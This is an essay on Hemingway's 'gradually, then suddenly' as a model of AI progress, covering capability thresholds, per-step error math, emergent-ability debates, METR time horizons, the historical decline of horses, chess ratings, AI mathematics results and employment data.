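# "Gradually, then suddenly": Hemingway's line as a model of AI progress

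## What did Hemingway's character say, and what is meant when it is said of AI?

"Gradually, then suddenly" is a stock phrase for change that builds over a long time and then seems to arrive all at once. It comes from Ernest Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises* (1926), in which the war veteran Mike Campbell explains how he went bankrupt. Writers on technology borrowed it to describe how new machines displace old ones, and later applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). People who say it of AI usually mean that the systems improve at a fairly steady pace, that most of the world pays little attention, and that the consequences then arrive quickly. The phrase is now common enough that the author Ryan Holiday and the host Scott Tong discussed it on public radio, in WBUR's *Where do those ubiquitous phrases come from?* (2026), as one of two quotations they kept hearing.

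### The passage in the novel

The exchange comes in chapter 13, in Pamplona, where a group of British and American friends has gathered for the bullfights. In Project Gutenberg's full text, Bill Gorton asks Mike, "How did you go bankrupt?" "Two ways," Mike says. "Gradually and then suddenly." The popular version replaces the "and" with a comma. The meaning is the same, but people who quote the line usually leave out the conversation around it.

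Mike has just told a story about his tailor, who once lent him another customer's medals for a formal dinner. Mike gave them away to girls in a nightclub, and the tailor wrote for months to get them back. Mike had also been paying the tailor a hundred pounds a year not to send bills. He went bankrupt right after the business with the medals. When Bill asks what brought it on, Mike blames false friends, then adds that he also had creditors, probably more than anybody in England. His fiancée, Brett Ashley, wants him to talk about the court hearing, but he and his lawyer were both drunk that day and he cannot remember it.

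The joke is that Mike doesn't answer the question. Bill wants to know the cause, and "two ways" leads the reader to expect two causes, but Mike gives two speeds of the same bankruptcy. In *New release*, an essay for the publisher Wordsworth Editions, Ciocia treats the answer as a wisecrack Mike can get away with because someone will always extend him credit or clean up after him.

It is also accurate, because debt can grow for years, a suit or a dinner at a time, while a court declares a person bankrupt on a particular day. In chapter 8 Brett introduces Mike as "an undischarged bankrupt", meaning that the court has not yet released him from bankruptcy. Mike may have owed the same sum the day before the bankruptcy order and the day after, but the order changed what his creditors could do about it.

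### From bankruptcy to technology

Tim O'Reilly, who runs the computing publishing and training company O'Reilly Media, quoted the exchange in its shortened form in *Gradually, then suddenly* (2019) and added that technological change "happens much the same way". He listed nine areas that he thought were in the middle of such a transition, starting with AI. He was thinking of companies like Uber and Amazon, where algorithms already decided who got what. He wrote that people took these systems for granted without understanding their consequences, and that the systems' effect on how markets work would become apparent gradually, then suddenly.

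The other eight areas include mobile payments in China, Dutch precision farming, gene sequencing, climate change and the loss of faith in American government. O'Reilly offers no way to tell a change that is about to break through from one that will stay slow, and it is hard to think of an outcome that would have counted against him. He used the phrase more as a way of looking at things than as a forecast. The blogger Jason Kottke treated it the same way when he shared the essay in *Gradually, Then Suddenly*, calling the phrase one of his recent favorite mental models. In a talk on the same principle, which O'Reilly Media summarizes on its site, O'Reilly gave one reason for the slow part: "sometimes the world has to catch up to an idea".

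### Mollick's thresholds

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, proposed a mechanism for this pattern in *Gradually, then Suddenly*, a July 2024 post in his AI newsletter, One Useful Thing. He argues that a technology's steady improvement matters less than the moments when it passes a threshold, the level of performance at which it becomes good enough for a given use and people's choices change.

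His example is the digital camera. Resolution rose year after year while digital cameras remained a niche product. Once their quality roughly matched that of a typical Polaroid, they came to dominate the market within a couple of years. They had only gone from slightly worse than the alternative to slightly better, but that gave buyers a reason to switch. According to Mollick, AI faces many such thresholds at once, because people can use it for so many things and it is good at some of them and bad at others.

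A tool has little practical use until it passes a threshold, and Mollick gave an example from writing the essay itself. The camera data were in an old PDF, and he wanted an AI to transcribe them and draw the graphs. OpenAI's GPT-4 had done badly on similar jobs earlier that year, and its graphs were nonsense. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were new then but have long been superseded, did the work almost without error. Mollick decided to give such tasks to AI from then on, though he would still check the results. He also ran one prompt, for a fashion shoot inspired by Van Gogh, through four successive versions of the image generator Midjourney. The first picture was laughable, the second was a passable illustration, the third looked like a retouched photograph, and the fourth was nearly impossible to tell from a real one. Side by side, the pictures seem to show fairly gradual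 progress, but the change is sudden at the point where a viewer first mistakes one for a real photograph.

Passing one threshold does not mean passing the next. Mollick thought AI video was close to being realistic and interesting, but he expected filmmakers to hold off on using it because they had little control over the figures on screen and the process did not fit how directors and producers work. Ease of use can matter more than power. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came with "artifacts", small programs that it writes and runs inside the conversation. GPT-4 had offered a comparable feature for more than a year, which Mollick considered more complete. But artifacts were quicker and simpler, and he used them to turn a startup's income statement into a dashboard in seconds and then to simulate hundreds of possible outcomes. So a tool can pass a threshold of use with no gain in raw ability, which makes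 it hard to infer ability from adoption.

The argument is weakest where Mollick turns to thresholds that are hard to see. Anyone can measure a camera's resolution, but he concedes that judging AI is often "a matter of experience and vibes". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored about the same on many standard tests, yet he and others felt that Claude had crossed an important threshold in understanding complex language. To illustrate this, he gave three leading models the speech in *Hamlet* in which Gertrude describes Ophelia's death and mentions the long purple, a flower to which shepherds "give a grosser name". He asked what the other name was. Only Claude correctly interpreted this as a question about the obscene name, which Shakespeare leaves out. One question about one passage is weak evidence. The argument also risks being circular, because if the only sign of a threshold is that the tool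 suddenly feels better, the threshold doesn't explain why it feels better.

His practical advice partly fixes this. Mollick suggests that people and organizations keep an "impossibility list" of things that AI has failed at in their own trials but can almost do, and retry them whenever a new model comes out. His entry for 2024 was a satisfying puzzle or mystery. Such a list sets the threshold before any model crosses it, so the person keeping it can be proved wrong. But the list is also biased. Because it collects near misses, it will almost always include something that AI is about to manage, and because each entry is pass or fail, it doesn't show the gradual improvement before a pass. Mollick expected progress to slow at some point, but said nobody could know when.

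People who expect the AI business to fail also use the line. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, quotes the whole exchange correctly in *Two ways it might all fall apart*, a post of August 24, before predicting that the AI market will collapse. He thinks the collapse could start with psychology or with unpaid bills, and the second resembles Mike's trouble with his creditors. He allows that the end may come suddenly or as "a slow fizzle".

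### Three claims in one line

Someone who says that AI advances gradually and then suddenly could mean any of three things. The first is that capability jumps, where capability means what an AI system can do when someone tests it, not how widely people use it. The second is that capability rises steadily but its effects jump. The third is that both rise steadily and people notice late. Each of these claims can be true without the other two, as a bankruptcy shows.

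A rich man who guarantees his partner's loan can find himself owing thousands overnight if the partner absconds. His debt jumps, but he can pay, so no court is involved, and he knows about the loss the same day. (The novel hints that something similar happened to Mike, who in chapter 8 mentions a former partner, the "chap who did me in".) A second man's debts might grow by the same small sum every month, while his creditors follow the accounts and go to court once the total exceeds what he owns. His legal position changes in a day, although the debt never jumped and nobody is surprised. A third man's debts and troubles might grow together gradually, as one shop after another stops his credit, he sells his horses, and he moves to smaller rooms. An old friend who returns after five years abroad finds him ruined and thinks it happened overnight. Mike's payments of a hundred pounds a year to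 his tailor hid his situation in a similar way, because they kept evidence of the debt from arriving by post without reducing what he owed.

In Mollick's camera example, capability improved steadily but its effects jumped. Programmers have described late 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, in the same way. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who says the models got "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", so that many harder coding problems became solvable at once. *ai can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about danger. It argues that critics who infer from the smooth progress of recent years that dangerous abilities will not appear without warning are confusing an underlying variable, which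 may well rise smoothly, with its effects in the world.

Anyone who expects effects to jump also assumes that diffusion, the spread of a technology into use after it becomes possible, will be fast. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* finds two separate disagreements behind the widely differing forecasts of unemployment, one over how capable AI will become and the other over how quickly it will diffuse into the economy. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human at chess after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars. After some twenty years of development, the cars still did not serve freeways or drive in snow when the essay appeared, because each stage had to be tested in slow trials on the road. If users then adopt a product slowly, crossing even a sharp threshold starts only a slow change.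 Even the camera took a couple of years, which is sudden for an industry but would not feel sudden to someone living through it week by week.

The claim that people notice late is the easiest to illustrate. In *November Inflection*, a programmer recalls typing a last line of code by hand sometime in late 2025, without knowing then that it was the last. The world was shocked when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, though *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* points out that researchers could afterwards plot how the methods had been improving in the background. Mollick has moved toward this reading. In One Useful Thing's *the twilight of the chatbots*, from 2026, he writes, without mentioning Hemingway, that people experience "a steady doubling of capability as a series of shocks". He notes that an organization that wrote its AI plan before the winter of 2025 was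 planning for a system that could do a couple of hours of work with many errors, and within months a single prompt could yield sixteen hours of work or more. But the same essay reports that several measures of the work AI can do are rising faster than exponentially. If so, the doublings are coming closer together, and some of the shock comes from the acceleration itself.

Attention doesn't always lag behind progress; sometimes people expect too much too soon. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* tracks opinion on how soon AI will match people across the board. Expectations of an early date spread through the field in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models (systems that work through a problem at length before they answer). Those expectations receded in the second half of 2025 and returned strongly in early 2026. Throughout this period, according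 to an account it quotes, AI was "gradually but relentlessly" getting a bit more useful every month. Since opinion swung while AI improved steadily, a wave of surprise is poor evidence of a sudden advance.

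## How can steady improvement have a sudden effect?

Some work is worth nothing unless every part of it is right. A payment with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a program with one broken line may not run. An AI system can get better at this kind of work for years while its success rate stays near zero, and then the rate climbs quickly.

### One task with many steps

Suppose a task has n steps and a mistake at any of them spoils the result. If an AI gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes the whole task with probability p^n. With ten steps, a p of 0.8 gives a success rate of about 11%. Raising p to 0.9 gives 35%, 0.95 gives 60% and 0.99 gives 90%. Increasing accuracy on each step by less than a quarter therefore raises the success rate on the whole task more than eightfold.

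The same formula shows how long a chain of steps the AI can complete half the time. Setting p^n equal to 0.5 gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and about 693 when p is 0.999. Someone who checks one step at a time would hardly notice the difference between 99% and 99.9%, but at 99.9% the AI makes a tenth as many mistakes, so it can complete chains about ten times as long.

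Real tasks leave more room for error than this. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own, can run its code, see an error message and fix the fault, so only the mistakes it fails to catch count against it. Mistakes also cluster, because a model that misreads the instructions will get nearly everything wrong but may otherwise get nearly everything right. This makes the number of steps matter less. The formula is best treated as the extreme case, in which a task's length lowers the chance of success the most.

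### The dispute over emergent abilities

Early language models seemed to show sudden jumps in ability. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a model's average performance across all kinds of text improved predictably with size, while particular skills appeared abruptly. Their clearest case was GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came in several sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Researchers came to use the term "emergent abilities" for skills on which smaller models score near zero and larger ones score sharply higher. Ganguli and colleagues worried that harmful abilities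 might also appear abruptly in larger models, with no sign of them in smaller ones.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced many of these jumps. Under pass/fail scoring, a sum with three of its four digits right scores zero, as does a nonsensical answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

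The p^n formula gives a rough idea of how much this explains. If the answer has four digits and the model gets each right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole sums correspond to about 32%, 53% and 95% on single digits. Carrying links the digits, so the true figures will differ. The improvement on single digits is still large, but it is more gradual, and anyone who had counted correct digits would have seen it begin before the score on whole sums jumped.

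Whether an AI is worth using for a job depends on how often the whole result is good and how long it takes to check. Suppose a person needs d minutes to do the job and k minutes to check the AI's attempt, and redoes the job whenever the attempt fails. If the AI succeeds at a rate s, the job takes k + (1 − s)d minutes on average, which is less than d only when s is above k/d. For an hour's job that takes 15 minutes to check, the AI saves time once it succeeds more than 25% of the time. If checking takes 50 minutes, it has to succeed more than 83% of the time. If the job has ten steps that must all go right, and each is equally and independently likely to succeed, these thresholds correspond to per-step success rates of about 87% and 98%. A jump in a pass/fail score can therefore be an artifact of scoring and still change what people do, because they also need the whole result to be right.

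In 2025 and 2026, research on this question has largely shifted from the size of models to the length of tasks they can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the AI-testing organization METR publishes its measurements, defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a person. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success against task length.

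Measuring progress by time horizon can itself produce jumps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily with task length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A line of models that improved at a constant pace would seem to improve quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and then slow down.

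### Many uses with different thresholds

AI has many uses, and each becomes possible at its own threshold of capability. Let c be capability on some scale, and let F(c) be the share of uses whose threshold is below c. This share grows at f(c) times the rate of improvement in c, where f(c) measures how densely thresholds lie around the current level. Even if c rises at a steady rate, the share grows faster where thresholds are close together.

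If AI capability rises from 0 to 100 at ten points a year, and the thresholds for different uses are spread evenly along that scale, AI becomes good enough for another 10% of uses every year for ten years. If instead 80% of the thresholds lie between 60 and 65 and the rest are spread evenly over the remainder of the scale, AI becomes good enough for about 13% of uses in the first six years and another 80% in the next six months. Capability rises at the same rate in both cases, so measuring it alone could not distinguish them.

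Thresholds fall close together when many users compare AI with the same alternative, as Mollick's camera buyers did with the Polaroid. They also fall close together when many tasks include the same step that AI does badly. If AI cannot reliably read a scanned form, it fails at every office job that begins with one, and once it can read them, it may become able to do all those jobs at about the same time. Thresholds spread out when users differ in how much effort it takes to check AI's output. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can accept a low success rate, while a hospital that has to review every line needs a much higher one.

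### Waves or tides?

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used a large survey run from MIT to measure which of these two worlds the labor market resembles. They took tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people do in their jobs, and kept those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. Their results cover 6,648 tasks, for which an AI wrote 12,078 specific examples. Five of 41 models answered each example, and a person with experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that they came from AI. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. Of more than 60,000 answers, 60% reached that level, and 27% earned a 9, meaning better than an average worker's.

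How suddenly steady improvement takes effect depends mostly on the slope of the success-duration curve, which plots the share of tasks an AI completes acceptably against how long they take a person. If the curve is steep, a model completes nearly all tasks below a certain length and almost none above it, so a small improvement quickly enables it to do a new band of slightly longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. If the curve is flat, improvement raises success a little at every length, which they call a rising tide.

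Mertens and colleagues found that AI models' success rates fell slowly as tasks got longer. The slope was −0.27, which means that when a task is ten times as long, the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by 0.27. A 60% success rate would drop to about 53%. When they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the slope was −1.08, which would take 60% down to about 34%. Newer models did better than older ones by roughly the same amount at every task length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% to just over 70%.

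This means that tasks of the same length have widely different thresholds. Some long tasks are easy for AI and some short ones are hard, so no single improvement lets AI do all the tasks of a given length. Mertens and colleagues conclude that workers are less likely to be taken by surprise, but that few kinds of text-based work will be unaffected.

The survey has limits. Every prompt had to contain all the information needed, so the models never had to search through files, use software or ask a client questions. The researchers capped answers at 700 words. They argue that the cap would have hurt long tasks most, making the curve steeper, and that most answers fell well short of it anyway. But a task that can be finished in 700 words may not contain a week's worth of steps that depend on one another, even if the worker says it takes a week. The workers estimated the times themselves, although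 the researchers calculate that these estimates would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into the survey's. The survey includes no model released after August 2025, so it leaves out what programmers noticed that winter.

Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the difference in slopes, since computing and mathematics jobs in the survey have a slope of −0.29, hardly steeper than the rest. Mertens and colleagues suggest that METR's tasks are more deterministic, with answers that are either right or wrong. It probably also matters that METR's tasks require an agent to carry out a chain of actions, while each survey task requires one piece of writing. By the p^n formula, length should reduce the chance of success most when a task is a chain of actions.

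### How long does the change take?

These slopes let us estimate how long AI takes to go from failing at most tasks of a given length to succeeding at most of them. A rise from 10% to 90% success changes the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, an increase of 4.39 in log-odds. Dividing 4.39 by the size of the slope gives the number of tenfold increases in time horizon required, and each tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings. The total is about 13.5 doublings at METR's slope of −1.08 and about 54 at a slope of −0.27.

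The time this takes depends on how quickly the horizon doubles. METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months, based on models from 2019 to early 2025. With the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, the estimate for the period since 2023 was 131 days. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. The horizons themselves were much less certain, but this calculation doesn't use them.

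Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of only 2.7 months, which comes from a separate fit to the leading models with a slope of −0.31. That fit gives about 47 doublings, or 10.7 years, rather than the 12 years that 54 doublings would take. The short doubling time doesn't mean faster progress, because on a nearly flat curve a slight rise in success moves the 50% point a very long way. For this reason, the researchers prefer to measure the change in success rates.

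METR's slope may also be too flat for this purpose, because a curve fitted to weak and strong models together can be flatter than the curve for any one of them. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a slope of about −1.9. The table compares these cases with the pure p^n model, assuming that the number of steps is proportional to task length.

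| Basis | Slope per tenfold length | Doublings from 10% to 90% | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| p^n, every step must be right | varies | 4.4 | 1.6 years |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks | −1.9 | 7.8 | 2.8 years |
| METR's data as a whole | −1.08 | 13.5 | 4.9 years |
| Leading models in the MIT survey | −0.31 | 47 | 10.7 years |

The first three rows assume a doubling time of 131 days. If it were seven months, their values would be 2.6, 4.5 and 7.9 years. Even the fastest case takes more than a year and a half.

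More recent figures from real work fall toward the quick end of the range. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the company's agents finish tasks its researchers give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), unaided success on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If log-odds kept rising at that pace, going from 10% to 90% would take between 2 and 2.4 years. The two groups of tasks also imply a slope of roughly −2.3 in March and −1.5 in October, much closer to METR's data than to the survey's, so the steep curve isn't peculiar to benchmarks. However, a slope drawn from two points is crude, the mix of tasks changed over those months, and some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

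Benchmarks can give the wrong level of ability even when performance on real work is improving steeply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's internal results with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and found the extrapolated ones 33 times as long at 80% success. For Google's internal results, the ratio was 41. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot give reliable horizons above 16 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

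All of these times describe averages over many tasks, and a single task can change much faster. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third. One model could therefore fail a particular task every time and the next model succeed every time, even if the average for tasks of that length took years to rise. This weakens the reassurance that Mertens and colleagues draw from the flat curve. An employer with thousands of different tasks would see a slow rise, but someone whose job is mainly one of those tasks could find that the new model does it every time.

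## Do past cases bear the line out, and when does it mislead?

Andy Jones, one of Anthropic's first researchers, made the fullest case for the pattern in a five-minute talk in summer 2025, which he posted that December as *Horses*. His examples are horses, computer chess and his own job. In each, a machine improves for years and then, within a short period, overtakes the animals or people who used to do the work. He hopes people will get the two decades horses had but expects a lot less.

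### Horses and tractors

Jones says that engines got 20% better every decade for two centuries after 1700. He says that horses were unaffected for the first 120 years, and that 90% of those in the US then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The counts show a smaller fall. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) gives 18.9 million horses and mules in 1930 and 7.6 million in 1950, a fall of 60%. Jones may have meant horses per person, which fell faster because the human population was growing. But with the census populations in Iowa Data Center's *Total Population for the U.S. and all States*, that fall is still only 67%. He also says that 93% of the 25 million horses of 1920 later disappeared. That matches the fall in horses per person over the four decades from 1920 to 1960.

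The table also includes tractors' share of the power available on farms, which the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode estimated in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001).

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Per 1,000 people | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 238 | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 153 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 105 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 50 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 17 | 97% |

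*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on LessWrong, puts the horse population 70% below its peak by 1950 and 85% below by 1960. The country lost between 4.5 and 6.3 million animals in each of the four decades, a fairly even pace. The fall did speed up in percentage terms, largely because similar losses came out of a shrinking herd. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, put the decline at 44% from 1920 to 1940, 46% from 1940 to 1950 and 57% from 1950 to 1958.

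Farmers kept horses long after they could buy tractors. In 1940, 53% of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19% had both, and fewer than 5% had only a tractor. Olmstead and Rhode give two main reasons. The first is that early tractors could plow but could not cultivate a field with crops growing in it, so a farmer who bought one still needed a team. Manufacturers removed such limits one at a time. A general-purpose tractor of 1924 could work between the rows, and rubber tires, which arrived in 1932, let tractors haul loads. It was the early 1940s before most farms could do without horses. The second reason is that tractors made horses cheaper. By 1925 a mature horse cost less than half its 1915 price, after inflation, and feed prices fell too. A farmer who already owned a healthy horse often had little reason to replace it.

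The sudden change was in breeding. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (the male donkeys that sire mules) typically fell by more than two-thirds in the decade to the mid-1920s. By then horses made up only 15% to 30% of the power that farmers were adding. The total number of horses declined slowly even as the number of foals collapsed, because the existing animals went on working. Their average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

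Horses in cities and mines also disappeared quickly. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates of 2.13 million horses off farms in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. According to Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business*, Chicago had 46,662 horse-drawn vehicles in 1916 and fewer than 2,000 in 1940, with the fastest change in the 1920s. So "suddenly" fits breeders and city horses, but the sudden change came a decade before the period Jones chose.

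The decline did not take people by surprise, either. *Decline of Horses*, a 1920s newspaper article, reported that only about half as many colts were born in 1924 as in 1918. The Department of Agriculture was warning of a shortage of work animals by the mid-1920s, and the Census Bureau's *1930 Census of Agriculture* included a study of why their number was falling.

### Chess, Go and image recognition

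Chess players have a numerical rating called Elo. If one player is rated d points above another, the first player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a draw counts as half a win. Jones says computers gained 50 points a year for 40 years, and that a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later.

The numbers don't quite fit together. Ten years at 50 points a year is 500 points, which takes a player from 250 points ahead to 250 behind and cuts the expected score from 81% to 19%. Falling from 90% to 10% takes 763 points, or about 15 years. The starting figure of 90% also looks too high. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 2006 as the year when the best machine's rating passed the best human's, with the program Rybka at 2,902 and Garry Kasparov at 2,851. At 50 points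 a year, the best machine of 2000 would have been rated about 2,600. A player would have needed about 2,980 to expect 90% against it, and the highest human rating on record is 2,882. Kasparov himself could have expected about 81%, falling to 19% by 2010. This is only a rough check, because ratings of machines and people come from different pools of games, but it still fits Jones's outline, in which a player who had beaten computers throughout his career became a clear underdog within a decade or so.

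For chess players as a whole, the change was much slower. AI Impacts found that computers took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to go from playing like a human beginner to playing better than the best human. They had been overtaking weaker players for decades before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the victory most people remember.

Programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human skill in Go, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). They crossed it faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) looked at a test in which a person or program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. Programs needed at least 14 years to match untrained people, then only three, from 2012 to 2015, to overtake a trained one. The benchmark for untrained people came from five volunteers, and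 the trained level was one annotator's error rate of 5.1%. Nobody labels pictures competitively, so the real range of human skill may be wider. Still, the comparison shows that the speed of a crossing depends on how much people differ in skill. A machine that improves steadily overtakes people one after another over many years if they differ greatly, as in chess, but overtakes nearly everyone at once if they differ little.

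### One researcher's job

In 2024, Jones and other long-serving staff at Anthropic answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new hires. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions Jones used to get had disappeared, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month.

If the same share of everyone's questions went to Claude, about 3,200 of the questions it answered each month were ones the old-timers used to get. The rest, roughly nine in ten, were therefore new, either because asking had become so easy or because there were more new hires to ask. Conffab's *Horses* (2025) describes the chart from the talk, in which the staff's answers decline gradually while Claude's rise sharply. Even in this case, the sudden rise was mainly new use.

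This was also one narrow task, and only part of Jones's job. Anthropic makes Claude, so its employees could start using it with few of the delays that slow adoption elsewhere. Six months is probably close to the fastest such a change can happen.

### Mathematics, 2024 to 2026

Mathematics offers better evidence than any of Jones's examples, because researchers measured the progress as it happened and forecasters had recorded their expectations. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, in late 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. Epoch later added a harder tier, whose problems can take experts weeks. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record of 13% on that tier, by GPT-5 Pro. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% there and 50% on the easier tiers. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to many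 of the problems. On the easier tiers, its model solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had solutions to and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch had held back. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Both differences could be due to chance.

By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached about 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Part of that rise came from corrections to the test. Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed twelve, and scores went up across the board (Digital Applied, 2026). By September the best score on FrontierMath was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

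AI also began to settle famous open problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In October, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems it is impractical to compute even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification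 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Steady improvement at mathematics should have sudden effects, because a proof with one gap proves nothing and computers can check proofs. But the gradual part was short. A benchmark score rose from under 2% to 94% in less than two years, which is a rapid gain in capability even after allowing for the corrected problems.

Many people close to the subject expected less progress. A February post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer, who believed mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. The blogger did not disagree, but noted that a few months earlier he himself would have said AI had yet to prove a new theorem, which was no longer true.

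In October, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who is more bullish than most, had predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. These forecasters had noticed AI and expected it to improve, but they misjudged how fast.

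The mood among younger mathematicians changed within months. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, and about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6, and well before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Working habits were changing quickly too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, though only 6% credited AI with a substantial part of the research.

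### Employment

The effects on employment look much more gradual. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, or fewer than 20,000 a month, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs.

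Job losses are harder to see when companies hire fewer people than when they lay workers off on a particular day, because nobody can identify who would have filled a job that was never advertised. The number of horses fell in a similar way. In 1940, according to Olmstead and Rhode, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. Many farmers kept their old animals, and breeders raised too few foals to replace them.

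The report names AI only as a possible cause. The decline began in the spring of 2023, when AI could do little office work unaided, so something else probably explains at least the early part. The 1.5 million figure depends on how long the earlier trend would have continued without AI, which nobody can observe.

### How the line misleads

Anyone who tells a story like this chooses the dates after seeing how it ended. Jones starts in 1700 with the steam engine and gets two centuries of slow progress before a 20-year collapse. But the vehicles that replaced the horse had internal combustion engines. If the story starts with the gasoline tractors of the 1900s, the number of farm horses peaks within two decades, in 1918, and then falls for about four decades. The "sudden" part is then at least twice as long as the "gradual" part.

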